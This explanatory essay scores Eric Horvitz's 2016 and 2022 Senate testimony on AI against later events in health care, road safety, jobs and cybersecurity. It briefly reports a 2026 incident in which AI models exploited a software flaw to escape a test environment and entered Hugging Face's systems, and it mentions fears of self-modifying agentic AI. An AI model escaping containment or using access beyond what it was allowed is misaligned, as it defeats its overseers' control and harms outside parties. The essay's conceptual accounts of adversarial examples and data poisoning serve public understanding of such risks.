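# Eric Horvitz's testimony to Congress on artificial intelligence, 2016 and 2022, and how it has held up

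## What did Horvitz tell the Senate in 2016, and how can testimony be scored?

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, testified to the United States Senate about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016 and 2022. The first hearing, on 30 November 2016, was titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The second was the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022), held on 3 May. Both took place before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so his testimony shows what a senior researcher told legislators to expect before most people had used such a system. It is hard to score because Horvitz gave few dates and almost no probabilities, and much of what he said described what AI could do rather than what it would do.

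Much of Horvitz's research is about how machines can reason under uncertainty and share work with people. His papers include work on when a computer should interrupt someone, what a person is likely to forget, and which heart patients are likely to return to the hospital. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and in 2008–2009 he assembled experts there for the "Asilomar Study", which later became a model for the One Hundred Year Study on AI. By 2016 he was a Technical Fellow at Microsoft and director of its research lab in Redmond, Washington. He was also interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a new nonprofit concerned with responsible AI development. He told the senators that he was testifying for Microsoft.

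The Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness, chaired by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, held the hearing. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), its purpose was to give a "broad overview" of AI, seven weeks after a White House report made 23 policy recommendations on the subject. A press release from Cruz's office, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the first hearing Congress had devoted solely to AI. Route Fifty's *Congress gets up to speed on AI* more cautiously says it was "billed as" the first. In his opening remarks, Cruz emphasized the risk of ceding leadership to China and Russia, and an Accenture prediction that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035.

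The committee's announcement lists five witnesses. Only four seem to have appeared, since the Computing Research Association (CRA)'s same-day account, *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), leaves out Andrew Futreal, a cancer genomics professor. Horvitz spoke first. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, then warned of a shortage of experts. In his written testimony, Moore (2016) wrote that one graduate with expert AI training was worth $5 to $10 million to a company's bottom line. Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, asked for open basic research, public contests to measure progress, and early coordination on safety. Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory spoke last and described an AI-controlled spacecraft that had been observing Earth from orbit for a dozen years, according to Engadget's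 *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016).

### The written statement

Horvitz (2016) begins his prepared testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with the 1955 proposal that launched the field. Its signatories thought a summer's work by a well-chosen group might bring a significant advance, but Horvitz notes that progress was slower. He then writes that research has yielded "an ongoing stream of innovations", many of them invisible, and that the public wrongly infers large jumps from famous victories such as the chess computer Deep Blue's win over the world champion. His best example is the Postal Service, which adopted machine reading of handwritten addresses in the 1990s. Faster versions of those machines now sort more than 25 billion letters a year.

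The statement then describes an "inflection" over the previous decade in how fast people were building and deploying AI. Horvitz gives several causes. Commerce, science and entertainment had moved onto the web, generating vast quantities of data, and storage had become cheap. Computing power had grown dramatically. Methods for learning from data and for reasoning under uncertainty had matured over thirty years, and one old family of them, neural networks, had proved surprisingly accurate at recognizing patterns once researchers had enough data to train them. The steady stream and the inflection are in some tension but compatible, because progress can speed up without a sudden jump. Both describe the past, and Horvitz does not say how long the acceleration would last or how steep it might get.

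Horvitz gives health care and transport the most space among the opportunities he describes. The mechanism is much the same in both, and he calls it a pipeline from data to predictions to decisions. For example, a hospital trains a model on its past records to identify the patients most likely to return soon after discharge, then directs its limited follow-up care to them. About 20 percent of the Medicare patients in one study were readmitted within 30 days, and readmissions cost an estimated $17.4 billion in 2004. Similar models could watch for infections or catch doctors' errors before they harm patients. He writes that systems for catching such errors "could save tens of thousands of patients per year".

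That figure rests on disputed estimates of annual deaths from preventable hospital error. Horvitz cites three: nearly 100,000, more than 250,000 and more than 400,000. He then gives a rate of "nearly 1,000 citizens per day", which only the highest estimate reaches, at about 1,100 a day. The lowest gives roughly 270. The claim about lives saved is modest enough to hold under any of the three, but whether the daily rate gave senators an accurate sense of scale depends on which estimate is right.

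He expected AI to help most on the roads by compensating for distracted drivers. He cited research suggesting that warnings, assisted braking and automatic braking together could cut serious injuries in rear-end collisions by nearly half. He said automated cars "promise" better safety and traffic flow. He described city-wide fleets of small automated public vehicles as a longer-range possibility, again without giving a year. He mentioned the power grid and education more briefly.

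Next come seven research directions:

- AI that works alongside people, taking turns with them on a problem and allowing for their blind spots
- finding causes in data, where most machine learning finds only associations
- "unsupervised" learning, which does without labels written by people, somewhat as toddlers do
- learning physical actions by trial and error, such as how to grasp an object
- "integrative intelligence", meaning the weaving of vision, speech and language into one system that can do richer tasks
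- hardware and data-center systems for training large neural networks
- tools that let ordinary developers build AI applications

More than the rest of the statement, this part reads like a scientist's survey rather than a company's, though several of the tools it names are Microsoft's. The tone is hopeful and noncommittal, as in the "hope that we may one day better understand" how toddlers learn without labels.

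Horvitz also lists seven challenges, starting with jobs, where he relies most on other people's numbers. He quotes McKinsey's estimate that "advanced digital capabilities" (a much wider category than AI) could add $2.2 trillion to US output by 2025. He also cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics count of over five million unfilled positions, and a warning from Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute that two million manufacturing jobs could go unfilled over the next decade. His own, more general view is that AI "will likely have significant influences" on jobs and that the income gap will probably widen without action on skills.

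Safety comes second and gets the most technical treatment. An AI system may fail because someone attacks one of its components, or because it meets a situation its designers never modeled. The remedies Horvitz lists come mostly from older engineering. Verification means proving mathematically that a program will stay within set limits. Control theory, the study of how to keep machines such as aircraft stable, can guarantee that a system will fail no more often than some tolerated rate, provided that its assumptions about the world hold. This condition matters because Horvitz's main worry in this passage is the open world, where such assumptions break down. He also notes fears that smart systems might modify themselves, and treats them as a topic for research.

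The five remaining challenges are shorter:

- On ethics, he imagines an automated car that must weigh the risk to its passengers against the risk to pedestrians.
- On fairness, he points to models that already advised judges on bail, and urges great caution about the data behind them.
- On manipulation, he writes that software to influence people's beliefs, without their noticing, is "feasible". The whole topic takes up three sentences.
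- On privacy, he warns that a model can infer sensitive facts from data that look harmless.
- On cybersecurity, he says that new kinds of automation give attackers new openings, and he singles out "machine learning attacks", in which someone slips false or biased examples into the training data.

Horvitz made six recommendations. He said the government should fund AI research, including work on its social effects, release its own datasets where that is safe, protect privacy "without limiting innovation", and pay for training and retraining. He also wanted government, industry and civil society to develop best practices for ethics together, and was open to formal industry standards later if they did not impede progress. He did not ask for a regulator or licensing. A skeptic can fairly point out that this suited his employer, but the other witnesses also called for research funding and cooperation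 between industry and government, and one of them worked for a university and another for NASA.

### Skynet and the question of dates

Horvitz's written statement does not discuss general AI, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Cruz raised the subject at the hearing. The exchange appears in the hearing record, which the Government Publishing Office printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017). Press and association accounts from the time also report it, but mostly in paraphrase, so Horvitz's exact words on this point are less certain than those in his written statement.

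Cruz asked, "Does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", referring to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to Route Fifty, Horvitz replied that there was a lot of hyperbole about AI, especially from Hollywood, and that the technology of the day was nowhere near producing abilities like Skynet's. But he said some basic questions deserved answers now, including how to stop systems from changing their own programming. CRA adds that he thought it useful to imagine the bad outcomes vividly in order to thwart them. "The things we do today are really important," he told the senators. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* quotes him as saying that people needed to "reflect and review what's possible". It also reports that the witnesses found nearer problems more pressing, such as who is liable when an intelligent machine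 makes a mistake. Horvitz said of liability that "things are unsettled in this space".

The other panelists were at least as relaxed as Horvitz about existing AI. Moore called these systems "idiot savants", able to search only the space that people prescribe for them. But both he and Brockman had gone further than Horvitz in writing. Moore argued that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, created the potential to move beyond single-task systems to general AI. Brockman wrote that "we're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", but warned that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades".

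Brockman was also the one who estimated when general AI might arrive, saying at the hearing that it could be "ten to a hundred years away". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled the same range in later testimony to the Senate. The range is very wide and extends to 2116, but its near end fell on 30 November 2026. Events could therefore test one part of Brockman's estimate, that he thought general AI unlikely within a decade.

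Horvitz's written statement gives no date for general AI, and none of the four accounts of the hearing, by Engadget, CRA, Route Fifty and The Register, attributes one to him. He made his firmest remark on the long run to the BBC in 2015, when he said of the fear of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Gizmodo's *Ted Cruz, Notable Human Man, Launches Investigation Into Artificial Intelligence* quoted the remark on the eve of the hearing. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*, covering the same remark, reported that he did expect machines to reach human-level consciousness, so he was not skeptical about how far AI might eventually go.

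### A rule for scoring

The usual way to grade a forecaster requires probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Horvitz gave almost no probabilities. Reading every "will" as 100 percent would not help much, since a witness could then earn a perfect score by making only safe predictions.

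A cruder method suits this material better, and it also works for the 2022 testimony. The first step is to sort statements by what they commit the speaker to.

| Kind of statement | What it asserts | Example from 2016 | What later events can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Something will happen, or is expected to | AI in safety-critical uses "will become more common" | Confirm or refute it, if the wording is sharp enough |
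| Possibility claim | Something is feasible, or could happen | Software could influence people's beliefs without their noticing | Confirm it with one clear case, but hardly refute it |
| Borrowed estimate | Someone else's figure | McKinsey's $2.2 trillion by 2025 | Test the figure, though most of the credit or blame is McKinsey's |

Recommendations such as "Congress should fund research" get no score because they don't describe the future. Descriptions of the field in 2016, such as the inflection point, matter here only for what they implied about later years. Some forecasts are conditional. Horvitz expected a wider income gap if the country failed to address the shortage of skills, so that forecast can be scored only if the country did fail.

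Each remaining statement then gets one of five verdicts:

- Borne out: events match what he said, on a plain reading of the words.
- Partly borne out: a substantial part happened, or it happened on a clearly smaller scale.
- Not borne out: the date has passed, or a fair time has, and events went the other way.
- Too vague: no plausible course of events would settle it.
- Not yet due: the date lies ahead, or the statement concerns the longer term and nothing has settled it so far.

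Scoring testimony requires judgment, mostly in deciding how long to give a prediction to come true when the witness named no timeframe. Ten years seems reasonable for the 2016 testimony, if only because several of the estimates Horvitz took from others cover about that long.

Horvitz wrote that efforts to use AI in safety-critical settings would become more common as the technology grew more competent, and he named cars and trucks, surgical assistants, commercial aviation and weapons. His use of "will" makes this a forecast. He gave no date or amount, so the ten-year default applies and any clear increase over 2016 is enough. The rule can therefore score even a forecast this vague, but only with a test that is easy to pass. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the verdict is "borne out".

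One way to measure how much Horvitz told the senators is to ask how likely the outcome already looked to someone who had not heard him. In information theory, learning that an event with probability *p* has happened provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. Suppose a well-read senator in 2016 would have put the chance of more AI in cars, hospitals and weapons at 95 percent. (The number is invented, but it can't be far off, since Horvitz himself cited Tesla's driver assistance as already on the road.) The forecast then provided about 0.07 bits. A correct forecast of something the same senator thought only 10 percent likely would have provided 3.3 bits, more than forty times as much.

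The committee had asked Horvitz for an overview, and the sentence introduced a case for safety research, so it didn't need a date. Still, he could have predicted whether driverless cars would be carrying paying passengers in five American cities by 2026. The prediction might have embarrassed him, but it would have given senators some idea of whether Congress had three years or fifteen to settle the question of liability, which he himself called unsettled.

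## What did he tell the Senate in 2022, and how had his account of the risks changed?

Between the hearings, Horvitz served on the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress set up and which issued its final report in March 2021. In his written statement for the second hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, Horvitz (2022) writes that he chaired the commission's work on trustworthy, responsible and ethical AI. That work led to chapter 7 of the report, on how to establish justified confidence in AI systems, and chapter 8, on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. He also co-wrote a guide to developing and fielding AI responsibly, which the commission published in April 2021.

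In March 2019 he had helped organize a two-day workshop at the National Academies, which advise the government on science. He describes its subject as "offensive AI", meaning the use of AI to carry out or improve cyberattacks. But the agenda in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) also includes a session on AI tools that defenders already used. According to the National Academies, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sponsored the workshop.

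Other commissioners also testified in these years, and their testimony shouldn't be attributed to Horvitz. In February 2021, for example, the Senate Armed Services Committee heard from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-chaired the NSCAI.

Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, testified before that committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on 3 May 2022. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia chaired the hearing and asked the witnesses to bring the subject "down to our level". Andrew Moore, who had testified beside Horvitz in 2016, testified again. He had since moved from Carnegie Mellon to Google Cloud and had also served on the NSCAI. The third witness was Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

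The Senate Armed Services Committee's stenographic transcript records the spoken answers, but a few of its speaker labels appear to be wrong. It attributes to Manchin a speech about a "digital Geneva Convention" that reads like a witness's reply to him. It also shows Lohn answering a question about current threats shortly before Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota calls on him to answer it. Neither passage is reliable evidence of Horvitz's views, and quotations from either are best checked against the printed record, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022).

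### Four subjects

The written statement covers AI for defense, AI-powered attacks, attacks on AI systems, and the use of AI in malign information operations. It is narrower than the 2016 statement and more concrete, partly because Microsoft by then had incidents to describe.

The best example of AI used for defense comes from Ukraine. In March 2022 a Russian group that Microsoft calls Iridium planted "wiper" malware, which erases data and programs, at a shipping company in Lviv. No one had documented this malware before, so a list of known threats would have missed it. Microsoft's Defender software blocked it the first time it appeared, using machine learning models and signals from Microsoft's cloud. Horvitz told the senators that the malware was related to a known piece. Machine learning is useful in such cases because it can generalize from old patterns to new variants.

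The main difficulty for such systems is false alarms, because attacks are rare in any large network. In a hypothetical network where one event in 100,000 belongs to an attack, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Horvitz cited a survey in which 51 percent of security managers felt that the volume of alerts overwhelmed their teams. AI can help by combining several weak signals, such as renamed files, stopped processes and odd network traffic, before it raises an alarm. Horvitz first recommended basic security hygiene, such as multifactor authentication and regular backups, which doesn't require AI. He also recommended research on automated defense, shared datasets, benchmarks and training.

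Horvitz acknowledged that there was "scarce information to date" about the real use of AI-powered attacks, and his evidence came mostly from researchers. In a 2018 study, a system learned from people's public profiles and posts, then chose the content and timing of messages to maximize the chance that they would click on a malicious link. In a 2021 study, emails written by a language model fooled more people than emails written by humans. He expected sophisticated actors to adopt such methods first, and the methods to then spread rapidly to other attackers through cooperation and the sale of tools. This is one of his more specific forecasts, although he did not say how rapid the spread would be. He wanted the Defense Department to join competitions in AI-enhanced attack and defense, and Congress to carry out an NSCAI recommendation for more research on AI-enabled cyber defenses at DARPA,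 the department's research agency.

Lohn (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, agreed that attackers had made little use of AI. Lohn's explanation was that ordinary scripts already scanned a network, exploited its weaknesses and copied its files, so a human only had to manage them. If that is right, AI had less to add than Horvitz's list of demonstrations suggests, at least until it could make the decisions still left to humans. Lohn thought attackers would want AI to make those decisions when they had too many victims to handle by hand or couldn't easily communicate with a target.

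The third subject, attacks on AI systems themselves, gets the most technical treatment. Horvitz distinguishes four kinds of "adversarial AI":

- adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a system fail
- data poisoning, which corrupts the data a system learns from
- model stealing, which extracts details of how a system works
- model inversion, which reconstructs the private data used to train it

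In a well-known demonstration of the first kind, researchers altered a photo of a panda so that an AI system classified it as a gibbon. They calculated which direction of change in each pixel would increase the system's error, then shifted every pixel very slightly in that direction. A person sees no difference, but the small shifts add up inside the model. In a cruder attack that needed no such calculation, researchers appended harmless code from a gaming database to the WannaCry ransomware, and an antivirus program that relied on machine learning classified the result as safe.

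Horvitz wrote that Microsoft had seen an uptick in adversarial attacks over five years, and "I believe the trend will continue." He recommended security reviews of federal AI projects, integrity checks on data and code, and research on more robust systems. Lohn was more cautious. He noted that few attacks outside the laboratory had been openly reported, and that nobody yet knew how vulnerable military systems would be in the field. Moore, however, told the senators that someone had tried to poison Google's systems while he was helping to defend them. Lohn used no classified sources or private company data, which may explain much of the difference. Without that data, outsiders had to rely on the companies' accounts of the trend.

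The last subject was synthetic media, or deepfakes. Horvitz's example was a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to call for surrender. He also described the "liar's dividend", where people dismiss real footage as fake because they know fakes exist. He expected deepfakes to become more sophisticated and to include impostors, generated in real time, that a person could control in video meetings. Later, he wrote, the country might face fabricated people who could hold persuasive conversations on their own.

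His remedy was digital content provenance, which uses cryptographic records to show where a piece of media came from and how it was edited. A camera signs an image when it captures it, editing software records each change, and the viewer's device checks the chain. Horvitz had helped develop this approach at Microsoft because he and his colleagues judged that, in the long run, neither people nor AI would reliably detect fakes. An industry coalition had released a technical standard in January 2022. He asked Congress to pass the Deepfake Task Force Act and asked federal agencies to adopt provenance for important communications. A missing signature doesn't prove an image is fake, and is informative only when most honest sources sign what they publish.

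### Answers to the senators

Horvitz's opening remarks covered only the first three subjects. He discussed deepfakes when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about malign influence. He also told the senators that AI was developing at a pace "we could not have predicted just a few years ago".

Horvitz's reason was that models were getting bigger, and as they grew "we do not see any leveling off just yet". Training the largest ones took specialized hardware and a great deal of energy, and he thought probably two places in the United States and a couple in China had enough computing power. Lohn said the ability to stay on that trajectory was "starting to look less promising because it requires so much". Moore was more optimistic, because both hardware and software were improving. Horvitz did not promise that the trend would last, but a senator deciding whether to bet on larger models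 would have got different advice from him than from Lohn.

Rounds asked what grade the Defense Department deserved for its use of AI. Horvitz answered for most of the country, giving it "a D, maybe a C minus", a grade The Washington Times (2022) also reported. He was grading against "the potential of what can be done", and he praised the department's efforts to catch up. Lohn wouldn't go as low as a D. Moore gave no grade but worried about seeing "lots of talk" instead of a concerted effort. The witnesses still agreed that the United States was ahead. C4ISRNET, a military technology outlet, quotes Horvitz as saying that the country led in science but that technical advances "spread around the world like lightning".

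Horvitz used health care as his example of wasted potential. He still called AI a "sleeping giant" there, the same phrase he had used in 2016. Rounds then asked whether full use of AI could bring cures for cancer within five years. Horvitz mentioned AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold, two AI programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and said he was optimistic but declined to give a date.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona got the witnesses to look ten years ahead. Horvitz expected AI to sort alerts better, with fewer false alarms, while people moved to more creative work. Moore hoped that one person would do work that took 10,000 people in 2022, but thought the country would still need "quite an army of humans". *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore* (2022), his written testimony, gave a far smaller ratio, with 5,000 people doing the work of 50,000. His written advice was more about organization than technology.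 He wanted the department to connect its scattered databases and have its own staff build AI tools within hours or days of a threat.

Lohn gave the most useful answer, because he said which step would cause trouble. Technology for finding software flaws and writing patches was improving, but companies were slow to install patches, since a patch can break a working system. Attack code could spread to hackers' toolkits automatically, without that delay. Unless companies installed patches faster, he warned, the world could end up "flooded with vulnerabilities" that people knew how to fix but hadn't fixed. Horvitz's answer was more dramatic and less definite. He asked the senators to imagine attackers using AI to plan and carry out a coordinated attack on several systems, rather than on a single target like the Colonial Pipeline, a fuel line that a ransomware attack shut down in 2021. He was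 describing something that could happen, as he was in most of what he said about AI that writes attack code.

### The two hearings compared

| Theme | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | A steady stream of advances, recently faster; the public wrongly infers large jumps | "Jumps in core AI capabilities" that surprised even experts |
| Source of danger | Attackers, but also biased data, unforeseen situations and perhaps self-modifying systems | Almost entirely criminals and hostile states |
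| Jobs | Disruption and a wider income gap | A global shortage of 2.72 million cybersecurity workers, which AI can ease |
| Manipulation | Feasible, and perhaps undetectable | Personalized phishing and deepfakes, with examples |
| Cybersecurity | One paragraph | The whole statement |
| Role of government | Fund research and training, share data, help develop best practices | Also secure its own AI, adopt provenance standards and pass a specific bill |

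The change in how Horvitz described the pace of AI is hard to explain by a difference in audience, because both statements include a short history of the field for non-specialists. In 2016 he used that history to calm expectations and correct the impression that AI moves in large jumps, although he also wrote of "jumps in the prowess" of learning methods. In 2022 he used it to describe jumps, and he admitted surprise.

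His two accounts of cybersecurity are more alike than their difference in length suggests. The "machine learning attacks" he described in 2016 are what he called data poisoning in 2022, and he used nearly the same words to describe them. But in 2016 he called such attacks "feasible", while in 2022 he quoted the NSCAI chapter's statement that the threat "is not hypothetical".

His account of manipulation changed more. In 2016 he did not say who would run software that influenced people's beliefs. In 2022 he described the operator as an enemy trying to steal a password or fake a news event. The 2016 description would have covered a company that used the same methods to sell things or hold people's attention, but the 2022 description would not.

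Horvitz again did not ask for an AI regulator. The security reviews he wanted in 2022 would have bound federal agencies, not the companies that supplied them. His advice sometimes fit his employer's business interests. When Blackburn asked about Hafnium, a 2021 hacking campaign against Microsoft's email-server software, he said the main lesson was that companies' own machines were less secure than the cloud. He recommended letting "the big tech companies" handle security. Moore gave similar advice about the cloud, and there are good technical reasons for it, but both men worked for companies that sold cloud services.

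### A change of mind or a change of committee?

The 2016 worries about unintended actions and self-modifying systems do not appear in the 2022 written statement. The closest it comes to describing an accident is a medical system that wrongly classified a skin lesion as malignant after someone rotated the scan. That error could happen without an attacker, but Horvitz includes it among examples of how attackers might fool AI. At the hearing he went slightly further, telling Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada that AI could be biased and that its use could challenge civil liberties.

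Horvitz may have come to think accidents and loss of control less important, or he may have focused on cybersecurity because the cybersecurity subcommittee had asked him about it. Moore's testimony helps to decide between these explanations because he also appeared at both hearings. In 2016 Moore discussed the prospect of general AI, but his 2022 statement dropped that subject and dealt with network defense, data and military teams. Lohn did not raise loss of control either, and no senator asked about it, whereas Cruz had brought up Skynet in 2016. Because witnesses from different employers all kept to the same narrow subject, the subcommittee's invitation is the likelier explanation.

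Horvitz's work outside Congress supports the same conclusion. A year before the hearing, he had led the NSCAI's work on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, a question that involves accidents as well as attacks. In March 2023, ten months after the hearing, he and thirteen co-authors published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft study of an early version of OpenAI's model GPT-4. *Sparks* argues that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general AI. It also calls for great care over safety if researchers give such models agency, because they might then act on their own and improve themselves through cycles of learning. That warning is not Horvitz's alone, but he put his name to it, and it is close to the fear about self-modification that he had passed on to senators in 2016.

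So he probably had not changed his mind about these dangers, though he had about the speed of progress. The choice of subject only partly excuses leaving them out. Horvitz had listed weapons among the safety-critical uses of AI in 2016, and the committee that oversees the military held the 2022 hearing. His own statement also describes defenses that automatically cut a device off from its network when they detect signs of ransomware. If the detection is wrong, such a system can disable a hospital's or a military unit's computers when there has been no attack.

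## How have the 2016 expectations held up?

The scoring rule allows ten years for an undated statement, and that period ended on 30 November 2026. By then, most of what Horvitz told senators in 2016 had happened in some form, though his statements about the economy held up worst. In many of his 2016 statements he claimed only that something could happen, which makes the overall record less impressive.

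| What Horvitz said in 2016 | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines may one day learn without human-written labels | Possibility claim | Borne out |
| One system can combine vision, language and other skills | Possibility claim | Borne out |
| AI advances in a steady stream, not in large jumps | Description that implies a forecast | Partly borne out |
| Catching hospital errors could save tens of thousands of patients a year | Possibility claim | Partly borne out |
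| Warnings and automatic braking could cut serious rear-end injuries by nearly half | Borrowed estimate | Borne out |
| Automated cars promise better safety and traffic flow | Loose forecast | Partly borne out |
| Cities may field large fleets of small automated public vehicles | Possibility claim | Not yet due |
| Digital capabilities could add $2.2 trillion to US GDP by 2025 | Borrowed estimate | Too vague |
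| Computer and information analyst jobs will grow almost 20 percent by 2024 | Borrowed estimate | Partly borne out |
| AI will likely have significant influences on jobs and the economy | Forecast | Partly borne out |
| Without action on skills, the income gap will likely widen | Conditional forecast | Not borne out |
| AI systems may take costly, unintended actions | Possibility claim | Borne out |
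| Smart systems might change their own operation | Possibility claim, reported as others' fear | Partly borne out |
| Fairness will matter more as AI advises on more decisions | Forecast | Borne out |
| Models can infer sensitive facts from harmless-looking data | Possibility claim | Borne out |
| Software could influence beliefs without people noticing | Possibility claim | Borne out |

### Learning without labels

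Large language models now do most of their learning from text that no one has labeled. During training, the model sees part of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the word that actually follows in the text a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times. Developers later refine the model with written examples and human ratings.

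Horvitz also hoped machines would learn "more efficiently", as toddlers do, but this part has not happened. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, while a child starting school has heard tens of millions of words.

Horvitz's example of "integrative intelligence" was software that wrote captions for photos. Current models go much further, processing images and words together in one network. They cut an image into small patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, the same form they use for words. To improve reasoning, developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out its working, and reinforce whatever led to correct results. Horvitz was right that these abilities would be combined, but he wrote of weaving separate competencies together, whereas mostly a single network learned them all at once.

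His picture of steady progress is harder to judge. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 80 to 95 percent. Its chance of finishing the whole task without an error rises from about 1 percent to 36 percent. The improvement per step is gradual, but for anyone who needs the whole task done, the model goes from useless to fairly useful.

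Legislators mostly have to deal with finished tasks. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had then got into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A description of steady progress would have done little to prepare a senator in 2016 for that, and by 2022 Horvitz himself was talking about jumps.

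### Hospitals

The claim about tens of thousands of patients can be scored, unlike the "sleeping giant" metaphor. The best evidence for the claim comes from a fairly simple prediction system. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) studied 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. Software estimated each patient's risk of suddenly getting worse, and nurses working remotely reviewed the alerts and contacted hospital staff when a case looked serious. The program was associated with about 520 fewer deaths a year.

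That is about 25 deaths prevented per hospital, so about 800 similar hospitals would have to match that result to save 20,000 patients a year. The number is plausible for a country with several thousand hospitals. But the study was not a randomized trial, and some of the benefit was due to the nurses.

Other systems have done much worse. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool raised alerts for 18 percent of hospitalized patients but still missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

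Newer language models look promising as the "safety nets" Horvitz described. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a model checked clinicians' notes and flagged possible mistakes. Clinicians who had the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The study did not find a statistically significant difference in patient outcomes, and it did not test the tool in hospitals.

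*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Horvitz's own group that he co-wrote, reports a more dramatic result, but from a test and not from patient care. The system it describes asks questions and orders examinations one at a time. It correctly diagnosed 85.5 percent of 304 published cases, while a group of experienced doctors averaged 20 percent. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, and the cases were chosen for being hard. The result shows that the potential is large, as Horvitz already thought in 2016, but it doesn't show that any lives were saved. No one has shown tens of thousands of lives saved, so "partly borne out" seems right.

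### Roads

Horvitz took his figure on rear-end injuries from a 2012 study by Kristofer Kusano and Hampton Gabler, who simulated how real crashes would have gone if the cars had carried warning and braking systems. They expected the systems to prevent fewer than 8 percent of rear-end collisions and to make the rest much less severe. In practice the systems prevent far more. *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Cicchino, 2017) found that cars with both features ran into the vehicle ahead half as often as cars without them, and had 56 percent fewer such crashes with injuries. A 2025 study by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, found that the reduction in rear-end crashes had grown from 46 percent in 2015–2017 models to 52 percent in 2021–2023 models.

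These studies count crashes and injuries of all kinds, while Horvitz's figure was for serious injuries, but the results are close enough to say his estimate has held up. It was a fairly safe estimate to quote, because twenty carmakers had promised in March 2016, eight months before the hearing, to make automatic braking standard.

The effect on total road deaths is much harder to see, because after a decade of better brakes, American roads are about as deadly as they were shortly before Horvitz spoke. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that 16,750 people died on them in the first half of 2026, down from 17,175 a year earlier. The 2026 rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles driven, the second-lowest on record according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. But the total is only the lowest for a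 half-year since 2015, and Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the rate as the lowest since 2014. Annual deaths rose to more than 43,000 in 2021 before they fell again.

The brakes could be working and still have little visible effect on the national total. Only about 7 percent of fatal crashes are rear-end collisions, and new equipment takes many years to spread because Americans keep their cars for a long time. Speeding, drinking and other causes can easily outweigh its effect. Horvitz's hope that such systems might save hundreds of thousands of lives worldwide is also still out of reach.

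*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is strong evidence, even though it comes from Waymo, where Kusano by then worked, because American regulators require operators to report crashes. But these are too few miles to show much about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the current national rate.

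There is no comparable evidence that automated cars improve traffic flow, the other half of the promise.

### The economy and jobs

The $2.2 trillion came from a 2015 McKinsey report, *Digital America*, which gave it as the upper limit of the yearly gain. GDP growth alone can't show whether the estimate was right. Output grew by more than $11 trillion in current dollars between 2016 and 2025, five times the estimate, but inflation and ordinary growth account for most of that. The gain is the difference between the actual economy and one without the new technology. Nobody can observe the second economy, so economists have to simulate it, and the answer depends on the model they use.

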